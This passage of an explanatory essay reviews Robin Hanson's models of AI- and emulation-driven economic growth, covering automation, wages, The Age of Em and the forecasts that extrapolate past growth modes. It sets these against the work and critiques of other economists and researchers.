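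The price of computing power is closer to $P$. Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing. With continuous compounding, that implies that computing prices fall by a factor of about 1.5 a year, close to Hanson's assumption.

The number of machines can also grow quickly without much effect on the economy, because computers make up a small share of output while people still do most jobs. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.2-fold for the machine population in Hanson's example.

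### Jobs only people can do, and learning by doing

Hanson tried several changes to the model. In one, customers still want some services from a real person, perhaps for status, so labour's exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise instead of falling. Wages are again a fixed fraction of output per person, and with these numbers they grow by about 30 per cent a year. This result assumes that people keep spending the same fraction of their income on human services however rich they become.

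In another version, technology improves with experience. General technology improves as the economy's total past output grows, and computers get cheaper as more of them are made. Hanson chose the strength of these effects to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. The effect is so large because cheaper computers lead people to build more of them, which makes them cheaper still. With Hanson's numbers, this feedback multiplies the weight of computers in the growth equation by about nine.

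### Taking over jobs one at a time

In the simplest version, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson therefore built a second version with a continuous range of jobs, $\theta$, from 0 to 1:

$$\ln Y = \ln A + \beta\ln K + \rho\int_0^1 \ln f(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad f(\theta)=a(\theta)h(\theta)+m(\theta)$$

The amount of work done in a job, $f$, comes from people, $h$, or computers, $m$. Jobs are ordered by $\theta$, and the human advantage, $a$, is the number of computers needed to match one person, which rises with $\theta$. The constant $\rho$ is the combined weight of all jobs in output. Computers do every job below some border $b$, people do every job above it, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper. Computers compete with people for jobs at the border but complement the people who work in jobs above it.

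Hanson calculated how long computers might take to go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters. He assumed that the human advantage over computers is three times as large at the second point as at the first. For computers to get that far, output per person has to rise ninefold relative to the cost of a computer. This takes four years if computer prices halve twice in that time, which gives a factor of four, and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, which gives the rest.

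Both numbers are illustrative. If output per person kept growing at its earlier rate, the same formula would give about six years. If the human advantage differed by a factor of 100 instead of three, the takeover would last about ten years even with the faster growth.

Wages in this version equal a computer's earnings multiplied by the human advantage at the border. They rise for a long time as people concentrate on the jobs they do best. Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if the human advantage has an upper limit, but they can keep rising if it grows without limit, and quickly enough, in the hardest jobs. Hanson got similar results from a third version that separated education and software from other capital. In that version, better software can appear as a shrinking human advantage, and much of the fall that Roodman and Bye measured is of this kind.

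### The assumptions behind fast growth

Hanson assumed that the economy can produce any kind of capital instantly and that nothing wears out. Both assumptions make fast growth easier. He also treated technological progress as exogenous, continuing at a fixed rate whatever happens in the economy. He considered this and his assumption of diminishing returns conservative. The model keeps interest rates constant whenever growth is steady, and it doesn't allow for new kinds of jobs.

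Depreciation and delay turn out to matter less than one might expect. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, studied a model with no technological progress at all, in which doubling both labour and capital doubles output. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

$$c \le s^{10/7}\times \$150{,}000$$

where $c$ is the cost of a machine that does one worker's job and $s$ is the fraction of output that people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated $c$ at about $15,000, so saving a fifth of output would be enough. If machines lost 30 per cent of their value each year, people would have to save about two fifths, as some East Asian countries have done. Delays of a few years in building machines lowered growth only slightly.

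Erdil and Besiroglu thus got very fast growth without Hanson's falling computer prices, because they had dropped his assumption of diminishing returns. Their estimate depends on how much computing a worker's job takes. They assumed $10^{15}$ operations a second, and considered explosive growth unlikely at 2023 hardware prices if the job takes ten times that. After weighing objections such as regulation and shortages of land or energy, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

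### Bottlenecks

A more serious challenge is to Hanson's assumption that each type of job in his range always takes the same fraction of spending, however cheap it becomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, assumes instead that tasks are harder to substitute for one another, so when machines make one task cheap, people spend a smaller fraction of their income on it and more on tasks that are still expensive. The economist William Baumol had described this effect in the 1960s.

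In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so automation approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. Growth stays steady, and labour still earns about two thirds of all income in the long run. People do fewer and fewer tasks, but the rest of production depends on those tasks. Hanson's accelerating growth and falling wages do not occur in this example, but only because some human tasks always remain.

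Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much such weak links matter. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks American industries had automated, and concluded that 87 per cent of productivity growth in private business since 1950 would not have happened if automation had stopped that year. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at any given task, so the economy gained by moving tasks to machines, which supports Hanson's mechanism. But when they projected past patterns forward, growth reached only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automated as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model would become infinite around 2060.

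### Wages under full automation

If machines can do everything, the bottlenecks disappear, but economists still disagree about wages. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys the models and includes Hanson's case with a fixed resource. If future progress makes capital more productive, rather than labour, workers' share of income falls to zero in all four cases below, but their wages need not.

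| How well machines replace people | Fixed resource, such as land | Long-run wages |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | No | Stagnate |
| Closely, but not perfectly | No | Rise ever faster |
| Perfectly | Yes | Fall to zero |
| Closely, but not perfectly | Yes | May rise or fall |

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages recover once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain overall from trading with them. Land changes this because nobody can make more of it, so each new worker leaves less for the others. Natural resources earn under 5 per cent of income today, far less than the 23 per cent that Hanson's exponents leave for land. A smaller share for land makes growth faster but doesn't stop wages from falling when machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

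Wages can fall even if land isn't scarce. When robots get cheaper, investors move money into them and away from equipment that helps human workers. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, wages fall if robots improve fast enough relative to general technology. Hanson's rates, 34.7 per cent for robots and 1 per cent for general technology, easily meet that condition. His forecast of falling wages therefore doesn't depend on diminishing returns, but it does require that machine workers keep getting cheaper quickly and that there is no work that only people can do.

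Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, was more optimistic. He agreed that wages end up matching the cost of the computing needed to replace a person, and that labour's share of income goes to zero. But he argued that total wages would not fall below their pre-AI level. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. The argument works if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. It fails if the zone also needs land, because the workers would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo replied that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. Workers who own no land could still lose, because they would receive none of the rents.

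The difficulty of physical work could also keep wages up. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to include tasks, such as moving and handling objects, that people find easy but that may need enormous amounts of computing. People could keep those jobs for a long time, or permanently if the supply of computing is limited or no amount of it is enough. Labour would then keep a positive share of income. Hanson had allowed for a similar case, in which the human advantage grows without limit in the hardest jobs.

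Wages also depend on the path to full automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data make machines more productive, which raises wages, while workers crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers them. When tasks are complements, the two effects eventually cancel exactly and wages stagnate, but when tasks are close substitutes, some jobs are never automated and wages keep growing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes similar opposing effects near full automation, as fewer tasks need people but machines give more help to those who still do them.

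## What The Age of Em kept, changed and added

The growth model estimates how fast an economy of copied workers might grow, but it doesn't cover how those workers would live. Hanson described that in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that brain emulations are cheap and applied standard results from physics, economics and other social sciences to many areas of life. In a talk about the book, he said he was describing what would happen if people did the least to avoid it, not recommending it. He gave more advice in the 1994 essay, for instance against delaying uploads.

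| | 1994 essay | The book, or Hanson's talk about it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Fall close to the lowest that any capable upload will accept | Fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities |
| Population | Grows by copying | Grows by copying, usually of whole teams |
| Who gets copied | A few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job | 1000 clans earn most wages (book); a few hundred people supply most ems (talk) |
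| Ordinary humans | Can live on investments, if they have any | All retire at once, on the same condition |
| Speed | 260 times human speed in one illustration | Typically 1000 times human speed |
| Bodies | Tiny physical bodies | Mostly virtual, with tiny bodies for physical work |
| Values | Copying favours people who value life even when it is hard or short | The same, and ems also tend to be workaholic, married and religious |

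### How the old claims changed

The book's forecast that wages will fall to near subsistence is looser than it sounds. Hanson expected this to happen once ems made from about 1000 people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1000 useful tweaks to an em's mind. In the earlier contract lawyer example, subsistence was $7,000 a year and one lawyer refused to be copied for less than $25,000, which is already within a factor of four of subsistence. The forecast could therefore come true before selection has changed anyone's values much.

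Hanson also changed his view of what kind of person would be copied most. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested that if docile minds proved the most productive, the robot world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of each of a very few docile people. In the book, typical ems are as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They are agreeable, but also smart and gritty.

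Hanson thought ems could be enslaved, but that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning them. This is hard to reconcile with his own numbers. If an em's work is worth four times what her hardware costs, an owner who pays only for the hardware keeps three quarters of its value.

Hanson had already given uploads small bodies in 1994. *Uploading*, an essay on transferring minds to machines, quotes his description of billions of uploads in one high-rise, some living among tiny trees under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. Faster minds need smaller bodies that they can control comfortably, so an em running at 1000 times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. By 2016 Hanson expected most ems to live and work in virtual reality, where beautiful surroundings cost almost nothing. But signals take time to travel, so two ems running at 1000 times human speed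 have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticeable delay. Hanson therefore put most ems in a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume.

Hanson also changed his reason for expecting peace with humans. In 1994, and again in 2008, he compared robots and humans to short and tall people, who mix too freely to go to war. In the talk he compared humans to retirees. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten institutions the workers rely on too. But a typical em experiences a thousand years for every calendar year, so those institutions would have to last a very long time by em standards. Hanson accepted that instability in em civilisation would limit how long humans and slow-running ems could expect to live.

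He was also blunter about people who own little besides their ability to work. He said that anyone without savings, insurance or a share in someone else's wealth would "be out of money and starve".

### What was new

Most of the book's additions concern how ems would organise work. The most important is the "spur", a copy that an em makes at the start of a working day, which ends or retires when the day is over. Hanson estimated that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, because they need no time off, and he expected them to do most em work. In his example, a plumber remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Every day a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one carried on to the next day.

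When Hanson compared a copy's end to a forgotten party in 1994, he was writing about copies that had failed to earn back their cost. A spur ends even if she does her job perfectly. The use of spurs is close to Shulman's 2010 proposal to copy a fresh worker for each short task. Hanson predicted that ems would think of a spur's ending as something they choose not to remember. He argued only that people who hold this view will do better in a competitive world, not that it is philosophically correct.

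In the book, ems' minds also age, although their hardware need not. Hanson argued that minds, like software, become harder to adapt as they fit themselves to particular circumstances, so after a century or more of experience an em can no longer compete with younger ones. Old ems can then retire cheaply by running slowly, since an em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed. Speed also becomes a mark of class, with managers running faster than the people they manage.

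Copying also makes new kinds of trust possible. Suppose a president wants to start a war for secret reasons. The president and a citizen each put a copy of themselves into a sealed "safe", where the president's copy explains the reasons. The citizen's copy then sends out only a yes or no. The citizen learns whether she would agree if she knew the secret, without learning what it is.

In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, Max Daniel (2020) asked for major insights found since 2015, and someone suggested *The Age of Em*. Carl Shulman replied that the book had added detail and some interesting smaller points, but that its biggest ideas, population growth by copying and the economic effects of emulation, were "definitely present in 1994". That is fair for wages and population, but the forecast that the economy would double every few weeks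 came later, in work Hanson did between 1998 and 2000.

### From 18 months to a few weeks

One of the book's two reasons for the faster estimate is the time present-day factories take to duplicate their own mass. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. Hanson argued that once factories can make workers as fast as they make everything else, the whole economy can grow at roughly the rate at which factories duplicate themselves.

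This mechanism differs from the one behind the 18-month figure, which came almost entirely from falling computer prices. Hanson wrote that growth in the em economy would depend more on adding inputs and less on innovation. In his growth model, however, doubling every input less than doubles output, so adding inputs without innovation would soon stop producing fast growth. The book's estimate needs returns much closer to constant, at least while the em era lasts. In 2008, Hanson had also thought that being able to make workers on demand "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". Quadrupling today's rate would give a doubling time of about four years. He relied on cheaper computing and faster innovation for the rest of the speedup.

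The other ground is historical. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times over the next two years) starts from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. For most of history nobody recorded output, so De Long inferred it from population. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates based partly on genetics, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

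He fitted two formulas to the series. One simply adds several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. The slow-growing ones start out larger, and the faster ones eventually overtake them. The other formula combines two such quantities, $x$ and $y$, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

If $a$ is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger $a$ makes the switch from one growth mode to the next more abrupt, and an $a$ near zero makes it very gradual. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, and Hanson's best fit for the change from one to the other was an $a$ of 2.4. Farming and industry helped each other, and his best fit for that change was 0.094.

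| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, CES |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as an earlier mode had. In the CES version, farming grew roughly 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry roughly 150 times as fast as farming. He also counted the shift from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, which grew about 160 times as fast. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives about two weeks.

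The simple sum gives a much wider range because it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller accelerations, and the next one might be small too. The two formulas have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 per cent for the sum and 1.7 per cent for CES. Hanson preferred CES, partly because he had trouble interpreting the 58-year mode, and the precise-looking forecast of about two weeks depends heavily on that preference.

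### The forecasts over time

In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message posted in June 1998, Hanson expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years (Hanson 1998). His growth-modes paper cited a median estimate of one to two years for the doubling time, with the change coming around 2025. In March 2000 he announced a revision of the paper under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* and said the revision basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century (Hanson 2000). In a later version, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

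The 2008 article gave a doubling time of a week to a month. Hanson reached this range by speeding up a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60 to 250, but that gives three weeks to three months. The published range fits better with the six-year doubling time in the CES version. The book's estimate of less than a month is towards the fast end of the corrected range, and the talk's "roughly every month" is within it.

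The growth paper's median date has passed without any such change. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew about 3.7 per cent a year. An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year. The forecast gave an even chance that the change would come after the median date, so missing that date by a year or so does not refute it.

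The CES version does worse on a forecast that is easier to check. It puts the crossover from farming to industry in 2020, with growth still accelerating towards a six-year doubling time. Its formula implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The comparison is rough because De Long published versions of his series with and without an allowance for the growing variety of goods. But growth in those years was slower than even the simple sum's 15-year doubling time.

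Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. In his series, world output grew 37-fold over that century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

Neither test shows whether the method can predict a new mode. A fairer test would apply his rule to the farming era. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of four to six years for the next mode. The CES estimate for industry is 6.3 years, though the world economy has not yet been seen to double that fast. Still, this forecast, if made in 1600, would have been much closer than one that assumed farming's growth rate would continue.

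### Too few transitions and poor data

Hanson had only two transitions between human economies to learn from. He added a third by including animal brains, though he conceded that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output. His estimate for the hunting era, which covers nearly all of the two million years, depends on two population figures from before 10,000 BC.

The data for the farming era are not much better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the population estimates in a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. De Long used the same estimates as Kremer, so Hanson's series has the same weakness.

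Garfinkel mainly criticized a different theory, in which growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger. He found little evidence for it, and thought it at least as likely that the industrial revolution was a one-off change. This is compatible with Hanson's distinct growth modes but gives little support to his extrapolation, since a one-off change doesn't imply another.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. He argued that a series of three exponentials has more parameters to fit and matches the data since 1500 very badly, and that people take it seriously mainly because they already think of the agricultural and industrial revolutions as sudden. Hanson's CES version partly answers the objection about fit by making the industrial revolution gradual, but it needs an additional parameter to do so, which strengthens the objection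 about the number of parameters.

Theories of smooth acceleration also have problems. If the growth rate keeps rising with the size of the economy, output becomes infinite at a definite date. In 1960, three scientists calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When Hanson fitted this kind of curve to his own data, it reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent.

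Roodman built a more careful version that allows for random shocks, and its median date for infinite output is 2047. He thought this showed that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up sharply or collapse. He did not take the date literally, since infinite output conflicts with the laws of physics. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, an economy as large as that of 1820 was somewhat unlikely under the model, so he accepted that growth may accelerate in bursts, as Hanson supposed. He also noted that Hanson's reasoning doesn't naturally stop at one more burst. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last, a mode that doubles output in weeks should soon give way to one that doubles it in hours, and the series still ends in a singularity.

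Hanson answered such doubts modestly in the IEEE Spectrum article, writing that it would be foolish to expect every past pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns. That is a reasonable defence of taking another acceleration seriously, but a weak basis for choosing between a doubling time of two weeks and one of four years. Much of what the book describes depends on that choice. For example, if the economy doubles monthly, a year-long journey to Mars is absurdly expensive, and the whole em era may be over within two years.

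### From ems to other AI

Some readers objected that other AI would arrive so soon after the first ems that the em era would hardly matter. The same objection applies to the 1994 essay, which also depends on a period when people can copy minds but not design them. Hanson answered with estimates from AI researchers who had worked in their field for at least 20 years. He had asked them how far the field had come towards human-level ability in that time, and in the talk he reported that they typically said 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, AI would take two to four centuries in total to reach human level. The book therefore assumes that other AI will be less than halfway there when ems arrive, which is hard to believe now that such AI does so much skilled work.

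Hanson (2026), in *The Age of EM*, presented the scenario again at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. But even in the earlier talk he separated claims about ems from claims that hold for "any sort of robot". Any robot mind is a computer file, so its owner can copy it, send it across the world at the speed of light and keep it indefinitely. His arguments about low wages and fast growth therefore apply to any robot that can do people's jobs, but he based his predictions about marriage and religion on the kind of people ems would be copied from.

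Hanson has also discussed AI directly. The programme for the Foresight Institute's *Foresight's AI Salon with Robin Hanson, GMU* lists long-term projections for AI, AIs as "worthy descendants", and insurance for workers against AIs taking their jobs. The insurance idea resembles his 1994 advice to diversify before wages collapse.
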